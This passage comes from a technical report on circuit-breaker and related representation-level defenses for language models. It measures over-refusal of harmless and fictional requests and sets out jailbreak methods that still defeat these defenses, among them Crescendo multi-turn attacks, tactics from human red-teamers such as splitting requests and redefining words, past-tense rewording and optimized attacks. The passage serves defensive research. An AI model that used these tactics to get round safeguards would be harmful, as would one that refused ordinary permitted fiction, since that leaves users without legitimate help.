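Researchers usually count refusals by searching replies for phrases such as "I cannot", which works well for ordinary models. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites a comparison in which phrase matching came close to the judgments of three human annotators on XSTest and OKTest. But a circuit breaker can also fail on a harmless request by producing gibberish, which contains no such phrase and so counts as an answer. A safety classifier doesn't help, because it would probably label the gibberish safe.

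Zou and colleagues dealt with this by also measuring the perplexity of the breaker's replies. For a reply with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. If the reply is a random string whose tokens each have a probability of 1/5,000, it is 5,000. A very high value therefore suggests nonsense.

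They don't say what perplexity value counted as a refusal or which model supplied the probabilities, so nobody can reproduce the 6.2% exactly. They also used perplexity only for the models with circuit breakers. If an unusual but sensible reply, such as one that mixes two languages, exceeded the limit, it would count as a refusal for the model with the breaker but not for the original model. This would overstate how much the breaker increases refusals.

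Repetition causes the opposite error. A model with a circuit breaker sometimes gets stuck repeating a word, as Wertheizer and colleagues' model often did. Once the loop is established, a language model assigns each further repetition a high probability. At a probability of 0.95 per token, the perplexity is about 1.05, which is lower than that of normal prose, so a test that flags only high perplexity would miss the loop. An engineer should therefore also check for repeated phrases, apply the same checks to both models, and read a sample of the replies that pass.

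Incoherent replies are also worse for users than refusals. A user who gets a refusal knows what happened and can rephrase the request, but may think the product is broken after getting half an answer followed by nonsense.

### Harmless fiction

A defense against role-play jailbreaks is most likely to hurt legitimate users when they are working with fiction, because novelists and game players use the same personas and scenarios as attackers. Apparently no study from 2025 or 2026 measures creative writing or role-play before and after representation-level safety training, whether by RR or a similar method, so any harm has to be inferred from related evidence.

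A villain's monologue is probably the hardest case. A blackmailer's speech to his victim may contain the same sentences as a real threatening message, and a breaker set that covers harassment would include such messages. The surrounding story changes the representations somewhat, but a breaker trained without fiction has had little chance to learn the difference.

The released circuit breaker refused to answer a user who merely mentioned that a neighbor dealt drugs and liked guns and explosives, while the original Llama-3 gave a sympathetic reply. A novelist's notes on a character could easily contain the same sentence. The breaker might therefore also refuse to help with a crime scene, even though a detective describing a body and a weapon gives no instructions.

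Small error rates add up over a session with a game character. Suppose a circuit breaker misfires on 1% of a smuggler character's replies and a session has 50 of them. If the misfires are independent, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. A misfire may also affect later replies, because the nonsense it produces stays in the conversation and the model rereads it before each one.

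The original models may already be poor at such characters. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had leading chat models play 800 characters from existing stories, 200 at each of four moral levels. A language model then looked for speech, actions and thoughts that didn't fit the character and rated each lapse from 1 to 5. The score for a character is

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T,$$

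where $D$ is the sum of the ratings, $D_m$ is the worst one and $T$ is the number of turns the character speaks. A character with four turns and one lapse rated 3 would score 5 − 1.5 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 3.8.

The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, so the models already struggled with characters who were merely selfish. They had particular trouble with deceit and manipulation, and often played subtle villains as loudly aggressive ones.

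Yi and colleagues blame safety training, but they didn't compare any model before and after it. Villains may simply be harder to write, and the language model grader has presumably had safety training too. Their test would still be a good way to measure how a circuit breaker affects fiction. An engineer could run the same characters on a model with and without RR. If the scores fell equally at all four levels, the breaker would be damaging role-play in general. If they fell only for egoists and villains, that would suggest the breaker was reacting to the characters' immorality.

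### An edit that also made models refuse harmless requests

Chowdhury and colleagues provide the best measurements of how restoring refusal inside a role-play frame affects harmless requests. They used the edit described earlier, which shifts activations at the start of the answer towards their average without the scenario. The edit is applied while the model runs, whereas RR trains the model, so the numbers don't predict what a trained circuit breaker would do. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the edit raised the refusal rate in two frames, the military briefing and the security exercise, with the persona left out.

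| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +59.2 | +33.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +74.6 | +87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +36.1 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | +13.9 | +0.3 |

In Gemma, refusals rose more for harmless requests than for harmful ones, so the edit mostly made the model refuse any request in the frame. Llama's average combines very different results from two adjacent layers that Chowdhury and colleagues edited separately. At one layer, the edit raised refusals by 77.5 to 96.9 points on harmful requests and by about 66 points on harmless ones. At the layer before it, the increases were about 31 points and less than 1 point. A weaker intervention at that layer gave much less protection but barely increased refusals of harmless requests, though answers in the military frame became somewhat less useful.

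The refusal counts also overstate how much help users lost. Before the edit, many replies to harmless requests in these frames were already repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. In the military frame, 81.8% of Gemma's replies to harmless requests had these problems, and only 9.3% gave useful help. After the edit, Gemma refused nearly every harmless request in that frame, but the share of replies with useful help rose to about 44% because many of the refusals included safe advice.

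The judge marked 32% to 43% of the unedited replies to harmless requests as containing harmful help, depending on the model. Chowdhury and colleagues can't say whether the frames led the models to write harmful material or the judge misread defensive advice. If the frames did have that effect, a breaker that fires on a harmless request inside one may be reacting correctly to what the model was about to write. An engineer should therefore read the original model's reply to the same prompt before counting these cases as over-refusal.

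### Weighing lost answers against prevented harm

Whether these costs are acceptable depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. Let $h$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $\Delta_a$ the fall in the share of those that the model answers, and $\Delta_o$ the rise in the share of harmless requests that it refuses or garbles. The number of harmless answers lost for each harmful answer prevented is

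$$R = \frac{(1-h)\,\Delta_o}{h\,\Delta_a}.$$

The table applies this to four invented services, each with a million requests a month.

| Service | Harmful share | Fall in harmful answers | Rise in harmless failures | Harmful answers prevented | Harmless answers lost | Lost per prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant, mostly plain harmful requests | 0.1% | 8 points | 4 points | 80 | 39,960 | 500 |
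| Same assistant, effective role-play attacks | 0.1% | 50 points | 4 points | 500 | 39,960 | 80 |
| Fiction platform, effective role-play attacks | 0.1% | 50 points | 9.7 points | 500 | 96,903 | 194 |
| Service that attracts many attackers | 5% | 8 points | 4 points | 4,000 | 38,000 | 9.5 |

The breaker fails on only 4% more harmless requests, but harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so the first assistant loses 500 harmless answers for every harmful one it prevents. The breaker is more useful to the second assistant, whose attackers use stories that get harmful answers from the original model. On the fiction platform, 30% of harmless requests involve dark material. Failures rise by 30 points on those requests and by 1 point on the rest, so the average increase is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 1 = 9.7 points. A deployer who used the WildChat figure for this platform would underestimate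 the loss by more than half.

The acceptable ratio of lost harmless answers to blocked harmful ones depends on how severe the harm is. Losing 500 harmless answers to stop one insulting message isn't worthwhile, but it may be if the message would have helped someone make a biological weapon. A deployer could therefore limit the breaker set to the most severe harms and let ordinary refusal training handle the others. This should keep the breaker from blocking most fictional villains and crime scenes, though nobody has published a test of this.

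The hardest number to obtain is $h$. At a harmful share of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 requests contains one harmful request on average and has about a 37% chance of containing none, so the deployer needs to review tens of thousands of requests or use a classifier to find likely cases first. The count of prevented answers is also too high if attackers try again, because someone who fails with one story and succeeds with the next still gets the answer. The novelist whose scene turned to gibberish may leave without retrying.

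## Finding the framings that get through

Whether those drawbacks are acceptable depends on which attacks still succeed. A framing can defeat a circuit breaker by making the model's internal representation of a harmful answer resemble that of a harmless one, by disguising the request, or by leading to harmful content unlike the examples in the circuit breaker set. The best evidence from models trained with RR comes from attacks that build up a harmless-looking context over several messages.

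### Gradual context

Crescendo is a multi-turn attack that starts with harmless questions and uses the model's own answers to move towards content the model would refuse to provide if asked directly. As in a long story, each message seems to follow naturally from the conversation so far, though the attack doesn't need a persona or a plot.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft used Crescendo against the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the RR version that Zou and colleagues released. They ran 20 automated attacks for each of ten harmful objectives. One language model wrote the messages over up to ten turns and could take back a message and try another up to ten times. A second language model judged the answers against written criteria.

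Crescendo succeeded in 64.2% of attacks on the original model and 54.2% of attacks on the RR version, a reduction of only 16%. In Zou and colleagues' single-turn tests, RR reduced Llama-3's average attack success rate by 90%, from 38.1% to 3.8%. The 16% figure is uncertain because, with at most 200 attacks per model, the margin of error on a ten-point difference is about ten points.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also doubted the automated judge, whose decisions didn't always match their own definition of a successful jailbreak, but they don't say how often or in which direction it erred. If it counted many weak answers as successes, the true success rates would be lower for both models, and RR might have helped more than it appears to have. Some attacks also seem to be missing from the results, since several percentages are impossible with 20 attacks. The lowest, 7.1%, would fit 1 success in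 14.

Other tests confirm that Crescendo works on the original Llama-3-8B, but their success rates differ. *MT-JailBench* (2026) reports 57.9%, while Lu and colleagues found 34%. The 54.2% for RR is therefore meaningful only when compared with the 64.2% from the same experiment.

RR's effect also varied between objectives. For instructions on making a Molotov cocktail, it cut the success rate from 55.6% to 7.1%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. For a methamphetamine recipe, the rate stayed at about 23%, and for converting a firearm to automatic fire, it rose from 52.9% to 62.5%. With so few attacks per objective, that rise could be due to a single extra success.

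### How earlier turns change the representation of an answer

To find out why Crescendo works, Bullwinkel and colleagues carried out five successful attacks on the RR model by hand. They kept the final harmful answer fixed and varied how much of the preceding conversation the model read before it. They used the small neural network probes described earlier to classify each token of the answer as belonging to the breaker set or the retain set. On single-turn text, these probes could tell the two sets apart almost perfectly.

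The probe classified fewer of the answer's tokens as harmful when more of the conversation came before the answer. This happened in both models, and the sharpest drop was usually between one exchange and two. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the conversation with a direct request for the harmful content, the share of tokens classified as harmful rose considerably. The answer's wording was identical each time, so the context alone changed how the model represented it.

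Crescendo may work because no single message contains explicit harm. The model's representations stay close to those of harmless text at each turn, and by the end the conversation contains enough context for the model to write the harmful answer without triggering a refusal or the circuit breaker.

The number of turns seems to matter less than what they contain. When Bullwinkel and colleagues put the whole history into one user message, the probe's results were nearly the same, and the RR model still gave the harmful answer in four of the five cases. This suggests that the model treats text in a user's message much like text it wrote itself. The single-message version isn't a practical attack by itself, because the attacker would have to write the model's earlier replies.

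They also masked the model's earlier replies so the final answer could not draw on them. In the methamphetamine conversation, the probe then classified more of the answer as harmful, which suggests that the model's own replies had helped make the answer look harmless. Masking had much less effect in other conversations, where the user's messages were probably more important.

The probe results have two weaknesses. First, all five conversations had already gotten past the breaker, so the RR model predictably represented their final answers much like harmless text. The original model had no breaker, so its results are more informative here. Second, the probes were trained only on single-turn examples, so they may have responded to a conversation's length or style as well as to harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate harmfulness from other differences. A useful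 control would have put the same harmful answer after an unrelated, harmless conversation of equal length.

### Whether the harm signal disappears or changes direction

A later study, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026), seems to contradict the idea that gradual context hides harm. Husieva and Alvarez tested Crescendo and two other multi-turn attacks, ActorAttack and X-Teaming, on ordinary versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart as the turns went on, especially when the model could read the whole history. They conclude that these attacks don't work by suppressing the harm signal.

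Both findings can be right because they concern different text. Husieva and Alvarez measured representations at the end of the user's messages, while Bullwinkel and colleagues measured them in the model's answer. A model could represent the user's messages as leading toward harm and still represent its own reply as harmless.

The two studies also define harm differently. Husieva and Alvarez got their best results with directions computed from multi-turn conversations, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their probes only on single-turn text. Husieva and Alvarez's directions for different attacks were not very similar, and the X-Teaming direction was nearly orthogonal to the other two. Multi-turn attacks may therefore produce a harm signal that doesn't trigger a breaker trained on single requests. Some of the separation between attack conversations and ordinary ones could also reflect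 a difference in style. Husieva and Alvarez's study is correlational and didn't test any defenses.

If the signal is still there but points in a new direction, training on multi-turn data should help. In Lu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3, adding answers from multi-turn attacks to the breaker set more than halved ActorAttack's success rate. With those answers included, Crescendo succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 34% against the original model. *MultiBreak* (2026) independently tested their final method, which adds another loss to RR. Its multi-turn attacks succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B 62.1% of the time without the defense and 18.1% with it.

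This improvement isn't specific to circuit breakers. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 to refuse in multi-turn conversations, Crescendo's success rate fell to 8%, and with DPO it fell to 14%. All their Crescendo results are multiples of 2%, so they may come from only 50 attacks, in which case 8% and 10% differ by a single success. Every method also made the model refuse far more harmless requests. On the PHTest prompts, for example, refusals rose from 13.7% to 57.3% with refusal fine-tuning, 41.0% with DPO and 52.0% with circuit breakers.

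### What this implies for a long story

Suppose a user and a model write a crime novel together. They introduce the characters in the first few messages, have them plan a robbery in the next few, and eventually reach a scene where one character explains a dangerous procedure to another. If fiction works like Crescendo, the earlier chapters would make the explanation look like part of the same harmless novel, and the circuit breaker might not fire.

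The opposite is also plausible, because Crescendo's early messages avoid explicit harm, while a crime novel may mention weapons and murder from the first page. Those words could trigger the breaker early, particularly if it responds to alarming vocabulary. A gentle story that turns dangerous only at the end would probably be harder to catch than an openly violent one.

There seems to be no published test of the released RR model on multi-turn fiction, so this remains an inference from Crescendo. The closest evidence comes from ActorAttack, which Husieva and Alvarez describe as building a network of fictional actors connected to the harmful goal. Of those attacks, 36.5% still succeeded against circuit breakers trained on single-turn data. But ActorAttack's conversations aren't necessarily stories, and Lu and colleagues trained this breaker themselves.

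An engineer can test the inference by keeping one harmful scene fixed and changing what comes before it. In the invented results below, the last column is the share of the scene's tokens on which the breaker fires.

| Text before the scene | Breaker fires |
|---|---|
| A direct request for the scene | 85% |
| Only the last message of the story | 70% |
| An unrelated harmless story as long as the full one | 65% |
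| The full story | 15% |

The breaker fires on 70% of tokens after the last message alone and 65% after the unrelated story, so length alone has little effect. The fall to 15% must therefore come from the full story's content. If the unrelated story had also lowered the share to 15%, the problem would be long contexts in general, and adding more fiction to the breaker set might not fix it. The engineer also needs to let the model write the scene itself, because if it would never have written the scene, it doesn't need a breaker there.

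Personas and scenarios may need separate tests. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) classifies jailbreaks by how they work and distinguishes role-play, where the model takes on an identity, from benign context framing, where a scenario makes the request seem less risky. Someone who sets up a character early in a conversation could use either technique or both.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) suggests that this distinction matters, though it tests a defense that strengthens the refusal direction while the model runs, rather than RR. Persona role-play succeeded 30.0% of the time against this defense, compared with 16.5% for fictional framing. In a simpler version of the defense on Falcon-Mamba-7B, strengthening refusal alone left role-play with a 38.0% success rate, suppressing a separate persona direction alone left 79.5%, and doing both left 17.5%.

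Researchers have tested RR on transformers, and Falcon-Mamba isn't one. In the same study, the persona and refusal directions pointed broadly the same way in the transformers but in opposite directions in the other models. Llama and Mistral may therefore not need two separate corrections. No published test seems to measure whether RR weakens the longer a model stays in character.

### People attacking over several turns

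A human attacker can change tactics whenever one stops working, unlike an automated attack that follows a fixed procedure. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues at Scale AI asked experienced red-teamers to attack four defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct through a chat window. Up to three people could try each of 240 HarmBench behaviors, and each person had up to 30 minutes per behavior.

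The red-teamers succeeded on 51.7% of the behaviors against RR. Six automated attacks together succeeded on only 8.3%, even though a behavior counted if any of the six worked. Each success took a red-teamer 13.9 minutes on average. A human reviewer and GPT-4o both had to confirm each success, and GPT-4o rejected about 12% of those that the reviewers had accepted.

RR was still the most robust of the four defenses. The red-teamers succeeded on 75.4% of behaviors against latent adversarial training, which trains a model to resist disturbances to its internal states, and on 87.9% against DeRTa, a form of refusal training that teaches a model to refuse partway through an answer as well as at the start. This is a point in favor of working on representations instead of output text. But Li and colleagues didn't have people attack Llama-3 without any of the defenses, so their results don't show how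 much RR reduced the success rate.

The fourth defense was Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling representations. Zou and colleagues reported a 0% success rate against it for every attack except one on its input vectors. The red-teamers succeeded on 70.4% of behaviors before its circuit breaker fired, and on 77.5% when they could continue the conversation after it fired. Cygnet did better than RR in the automated tests but worse against people, so low success rates for automated attacks don't reliably predict how well a model will resist human attackers.

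The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of multiple turns. The red-teamers could also use their own judgment, start over and change how randomly the model chose its words, and no comparison group was limited to a single message. Still, about 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks, across all four defenses, took more than one turn.

The success rate of fiction can't be calculated from Li and colleagues' results. The researchers labeled each successful conversation with its main tactic and grouped fictional scenarios with urgent and emotional ones under "request framing." They reported tactics only for successful attacks, so a tactic may be rare in their results because it failed or because few people tried it.

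The red-teamers' written comments are more informative, though only some red-teamers answered the survey. Against RR, they succeeded by acting innocent, disguising the content and splitting a harmful request into turns that looked harmless. Direct and aggressive requests were almost useless. Once the model had produced gibberish, it couldn't recover, so they had to go back to an earlier point in the conversation or start again. A breaker that fires once can therefore slow a long attack, even if the attacker eventually succeeds.

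Their comments on role-play are mixed. One described an "RR (virology)" model as "nigh-immune" to fictionalization, but this may have been the RMU model, which Li and colleagues used to test whether people could recover knowledge of biology. Another found Cygnet less susceptible to fiction than other models, but got some harmful answers by asking it to play certain characters. These are only a few people's impressions, but they suggest that fiction sometimes works against circuit breakers, though not reliably.

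### Disguised requests

A frame can also make the harm harder to recognize from the prompt by changing the request itself. Chua and colleagues measured this effect with paraphrases and code, but the harm signal partly or fully returned in the answers, where a circuit breaker could still activate.

In Zou and colleagues' tests, RR stopped most translated requests and most of PAIR's rewordings, so it evidently doesn't depend entirely on how a request is phrased.

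New vocabulary may be a bigger problem. Several red-teamers told Li and colleagues that RR seemed to produce gibberish in response to particular words, and that replacing or redefining those words often got around it. This fits the earlier observation that the released breaker reacts to alarming words in harmless requests. If it relies on such words, it will interrupt some innocent conversations and miss some harmful ones. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, also mention that people were getting past RR with simple changes to the spacing of harmful text. Neither source gives a success rate for these tactics.

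Fiction makes it easier to disguise a harmful request with invented terms, because an invented world can have its own names for things without seeming suspicious. Tests should therefore include stories that disguise requests this way, each paired with a harmless story that uses the same terms.

Putting a harmful request in the past tense can also get it past a model's refusals. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) rewrote harmful requests as questions about how people used to do something. GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests, but 88% when the attacker could try 20 past-tense rewordings of each. Future-tense versions worked less well, which suggests that models treat questions about history as safer than hypothetical ones. This matters for role-play because stories are often in the past tense, and one of Chowdhury and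 colleagues' four frames was a historical case study.

These results come from ordinary models with refusal training, so they don't show that a past-tense request would get past RR. The breaker could still fire on the answer, which would contain much the same harmful information in either tense. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion added past-tense examples to GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data, the model learned to refuse such requests.

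### Harmful content unlike the breaker set

RR can also fail when a frame leads to harmful text unlike any the breaker was trained on. The breaker may not respond to such text even when the harm signal is strong. The harm-category study described earlier found such gaps on Llama-3, and *AmpleGCG-Plus* suggests that one may explain why a few nonsense suffixes got past RR.

The firearm objective in the Crescendo experiment may be another example. It was the only conversation where the share of tokens classified as harmful didn't drop sharply when the model read a second exchange. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that content like this may lie outside the breaker set. It was also among the objectives on which RR gave no measurable protection. But they didn't search the breaker set for similar examples, so their explanation is a guess.

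For role-play, the form of the text matters as well as its subject. If breakers mainly learn to recognize instructions, they should do worse on persuasive or narrative text. The Crescendo results allow a rough check. Six of the ten objectives asked for instructions, and the other four asked for a blog post, a phishing email, a propaganda piece and a story. Averaged over objectives, the success rates were:

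| Type of text | Original Llama-3 | Llama-3 + RR | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 51.4% | 39.1% | 12.3 points |
| Other forms | 82.2% | 70.0% | 12.1 points |

The RR model did much worse on the other forms, but so did the original model, and RR lowered both averages by about 12 points. The higher success rate on those forms therefore seems to reflect the original model's weakness more than a weakness in the circuit breaker. The story, which was about the sexual exploitation of children, had the highest success rate on both models, at 100% and 94.4%. Subject and form vary together in these ten objectives, so we can't tell from them whether RR would protect equally well against the same dangerous content in a manual and in a character's speech.

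### Is RR attack-agnostic?

Zou and colleagues argue that RR is attack-agnostic because a defender needs to cover only a well-defined set of harmful outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this almost directly by keeping a harmful output fixed and changing only the text before it. The model's representation of that output changed so much that a probe mostly stopped classifying it as harmful. The breaker therefore has to recognize the outputs it covers in many different contexts.

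Zou and colleagues claimed robustness only for single-turn conversations, so the Crescendo and red-teaming results don't contradict their claim. The results do make it less useful, since people normally use chat assistants over many turns.

Four of the five Crescendo conversations still worked as a single message, so accumulated context seems to defeat the breaker even within one turn. This may be only a small exception to the breaker's success against single-turn attacks, because those messages contained replies that the model had already written in a successful attack. It is unknown whether a long story written entirely by the attacker would have the same effect.

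Optimized attacks are harder to counter this way. With access to the model's internals, Schwinn and Geisler succeeded on 100% of requests against both released RR models. The original paper had reported attack success rates of 9.6% for Llama-3 and 15.7% for Mistral. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also reports a 100% success rate on HarmBench for an attack that adapts to the defense. Schwinn and Geisler add that their method works equally well on several ordinary models and matters mainly for models with public weights.

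"Attack-agnostic" therefore overstates RR's protection, even for single messages. RR greatly reduces the success of many single-turn attacks absent from its training data, including well-known personas, but its protection depends on the model and on how much context surrounds the harmful text. The table sorts the evidence by type of frame or attack.

| Frame or attack | Evidence | Did RR hold? |
|---|---|---|
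| Well-known personas and other human-written prompts, single message | RR models: 0.0% on Llama-3 and 6.8% on Mistral (Zou and colleagues) | Mostly |
| Nested story, single message | RR models: low harm score on Llama-3.1, no improvement on Qwen-2.5 (Chua and colleagues) | Depends on the model |
| Gradual context over several turns | RR model: 54.2%, compared with 64.2% without RR (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | No |
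| Mixed tactics by people, usually over several turns | RR model: 51.7% (Li and colleagues) | No, but better than three other defenses |
| Fictional actors over several turns | Circuit breakers trained on single-turn data: 36.5%, compared with 58.5% without them (Lu and colleagues) | Partly |
| Long story or lasting persona over several turns | No direct test found; inference from Crescendo | Unknown |
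| Translated request | RR models: 3.5% on Llama-3 and 7.3% on Mistral (Zou and colleagues) | Mostly |
| Replaced or redefined words | RR model: red-teamers' comments, no success rate (Li and colleagues) | Not always |
| Past-tense request | Ordinary models: 88% on GPT-4o within 20 attempts (Andriushchenko and Flammarion) | Unknown |
| Harm categories missing from the breaker set | Circuit breakers trained on one category at a time (Zou and colleagues) | Partly, depending on how similar the harms are |
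| Optimized attack with internal access | RR models: 100% (Schwinn and Geisler) | No |

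## Choosing another representation-level method

A model trained with RR may still answer with nonsense, fail on harmless requests that look dangerous, or miss harm that builds up over a long conversation. The training recipe may also work poorly on a new model. Researchers have published several alternatives that each address one or two of these problems. Some retrain the model, while others leave its weights unchanged and read or edit representations as it runs. Few of the papers test personas or fiction directly, so an engineer often has to judge a method by its results on a related attack.

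### RepBend

RR's rerouting loss accepts any direction orthogonal to the original one, including directions that lead to gibberish. Yousefpour and colleagues designed RepBend to send harmful text somewhere more specific. It also trains low-rank adapters and compares the new model with the frozen original, but its loss has four terms:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v_s\rVert_2 - \alpha\lVert v_u\rVert_2 - \beta\,S(A_u) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

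Here $v_s$ and $v_u$ are the differences between a text's new representation and its original one. For $v_s$, the text is a harmless request with its answer or a harmful request with a refusal. For $v_u$, it is a harmful request with a harmful answer. The set $A_u$ contains the new representations of harmful requests, some followed by harmful answers and some by refusals. $S$ is the average cosine similarity over all pairs in $A_u$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new model's next-token probabilities on harmless text differ from the original model's.

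The $v_s$ term works like RR's retain loss, and the KL term protects the model's outputs on harmless text as well as its representations. The $v_u$ term pushes harmful text away from its original representation, as measured by straight-line distance. In the earlier two-dimensional example, moving a representation from (3, 4) to either (4, −3) or (40, −30) brings RR's loss to 0. With $\alpha = 1$, RepBend's $v_u$ term is −7.07 for the shorter vector and −50.25 for the longer one, so training can keep lowering the loss by making the vector longer. Simko and colleagues point out that this distance can grow without limit, and the engineer has to decide when to stop.

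The similarity term is meant to produce refusals. It draws the members of $A_u$ together, and because the $v_s$ term holds the refusals near their original positions, the harmful answers should move more than the refusals do. In one example, a model trained with RepBend refused to write a deceptive email. When Yousefpour and colleagues forced the reply to start with the email's subject line, the model produced random tokens, so an attacker who gets past the refusal may still get gibberish.

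The table compares RepBend with the circuit breakers that Yousefpour's team trained and with those that Zou and colleagues released. It divides the attacks into prompt attacks, which need only a chat window, and a second group consisting of GCG, prefilling and optimized input vectors.

| Measure | Mistral: own breaker | Mistral: released | Mistral: RepBend | Llama-3: own breaker | Llama-3: released | Llama-3: RepBend |
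|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN prompts, ASR | 4.69% | 1.56% | 0.50% | 0.25% | 0.56% | 0.75% |
| Five prompt attacks, average ASR | 13.87% | 11.43% | 3.53% | 2.90% | 6.64% | 3.00% |
| Three other attacks, average ASR | 28.05% | 12.15% | 2.78% | 17.99% | 10.17% | 3.33% |
| Harmless jailbreak-style requests answered | 97.6% | 82.0% | 93.6% | 89.2% | 52.4% | 89.2% |
| Average of eight capability tests | 58.97 | 58.93 | 57.68 | 66.58 | 66.47 | 65.90 |

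On Mistral, RepBend has the lowest attack success rate in every row. On Llama-3, its advantage over the team's own circuit breaker comes entirely from attacks that need more than chat access. Its 0.75% attack success rate on DAN prompts probably means 12 successes in 1,600, compared with 4 and 9 for the two circuit breakers. An engineer worried about personas on Llama-3 therefore has little reason to switch to RepBend.

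Other teams had much worse results with RepBend. When Chua and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.1-8B, the model had very low attack scores but refused 87.8% of XSTest's harmless questions. Qwen-2.5-7B refused all of them after the training, and its conversation score fell from 0.824 to 0.100.

Simko and colleagues tested the released Llama-3 version of RepBend and found that its accuracy on GSM8K's arithmetic problems had dropped from 75% to 49%. In some answers it started the calculation correctly and then broke down into fragments of words. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where RepBend's average is only 1.2 points below the original model's 67.14. GSM8K is one of the eight tests in that average, so scores on the other seven would have had to rise by a combined total of about 16 points. A different version of the model or a different prompt format could explain the disagreement.

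The collapse on Qwen isn't inevitable, since Yousefpour and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with RepBend that answered 82.2% of XSTest. But they acknowledge that the method can be sensitive to its settings, especially the weights of the loss terms. An engineer who tries it should check over-refusal and arithmetic throughout training, because a badly damaged model can still get excellent results on attack tests.

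### Contrastive training with a triplet loss

Simko and colleagues replaced RepBend's open-ended distances with relative ones. They borrowed the triplet loss, which computer vision researchers developed for recognizing faces. It compares an anchor $a$ with a positive example $p$, which should be close to it, and a negative example $n$, which should be farther away:

$$L_T = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\big).$$

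The loss is 0 when the anchor is closer to $p$ than to $n$ by at least the margin $m$. The distance $d$ combines straight-line and cosine distance in equal parts.

For harmful text, the anchor is the text's new representation, the positive example is the average new representation of the harmful texts in the batch, and the negative example is the text's own original representation. This pulls the new representations of harmful texts together and pushes them away from their original ones. For harmless text, the positive example is the original representation and the negative example is the same harmful average. A KL term again protects the model's outputs on harmless text.

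Simko and colleagues used a margin of 1,500 for harmful text. Suppose a harmful text starts 400 units from the harmful average and 1,000 from its original representation. The loss is 400 − 1,000 + 1,500 = 900. If training moves the text to 200 units from the average and 1,800 from the original, the sum is −100, so the loss is 0. Training then stops pushing this text, whereas RepBend's distance term would keep pushing it.

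The triplet loss for harmless text requires a gap between the new model's representations of harmful and harmless text. RR and RepBend lack this requirement, and RR's loss allows the two to end up close together. Harmless stories about crime seem likely to lie close to harmful text, and if they do, a deployer of a fiction product would want this gap. But the gap depends on the training data including harmless stories.

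A second version adds adversarial training. Zou and colleagues got past the model's refusals by removing the requests from some of their examples. Simko and colleagues instead insert a small linear module at a randomly chosen layer and train it to make the model give harmful answers. They collect 30% of the harmful representations from the model while it is under this attack.

The table gives their results on Llama-3, scored with StrongREJECT because the HarmBench judge often counts incoherent replies as successes. REINFORCE-GCG is a variant of GCG that succeeded more often against the original model.

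| Model | GCG | REINFORCE-GCG | Optimized input vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3 | 18.8% | 40.0% | 90.2% |
| Released circuit breaker | 1.4% | 3.8% | 29.3% |
| Released RepBend | 0.0% | 6.3% | 39.0% |
| Triplet loss | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.2% |
| Triplet loss with adversarial training | 0.0% | 2.5% | 4.9% |

The triplet models did best overall, but the samples are small. With 80 requests, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%. The input-vector column covers only 41 requests, each attacked with six settings. On Mistral, the triplet model's rate under that attack was 34.2% and the circuit breaker's was 41.5%, a difference of three requests. With the HarmBench judge, the order reversed, with 97.6% for the triplet model and 85.4% for the circuit breaker.

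Simko and colleagues tested no persona or fiction attacks. The closest evidence is the ratio described earlier, which falls when translation or random capitals weaken a defense's effect. With straight-line distance, the ratio averaged 0.63 for the circuit breaker, 0.70 for RepBend and 0.80 for both triplet models. The triplet loss's effect therefore depends less on surface form than the effects of the other two defenses. This is encouraging for role-play, but a story changes the context of a harmful answer much more than capital letters do.

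On Llama-3, the triplet models scored higher than the original model or within two points of it on every capability test. Those tests don't measure over-refusal, and Simko and colleagues warn that their models may reply incoherently when they mistake a harmless request for a harmful one. The adversarial version takes up to 12 hours to train on one H200 GPU, while an RR run takes about 20 minutes on an older A100.

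### HARC

HARC addresses the failure that persona attacks seem to cause, where the model represents a request as harmful but doesn't refuse it. Training could use that representation to make the model refuse.

HARC measures harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at the chat-template token after it:

$$p_{\text{harm}} = \cos(h_{\text{request}}, v_{\text{harm}}), \qquad p_{\text{ref}} = \cos(h_{\text{after}}, v_{\text{ref}}).$$

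For a harmful prompt, the loss is

$$L_h = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

and for a harmless one it is

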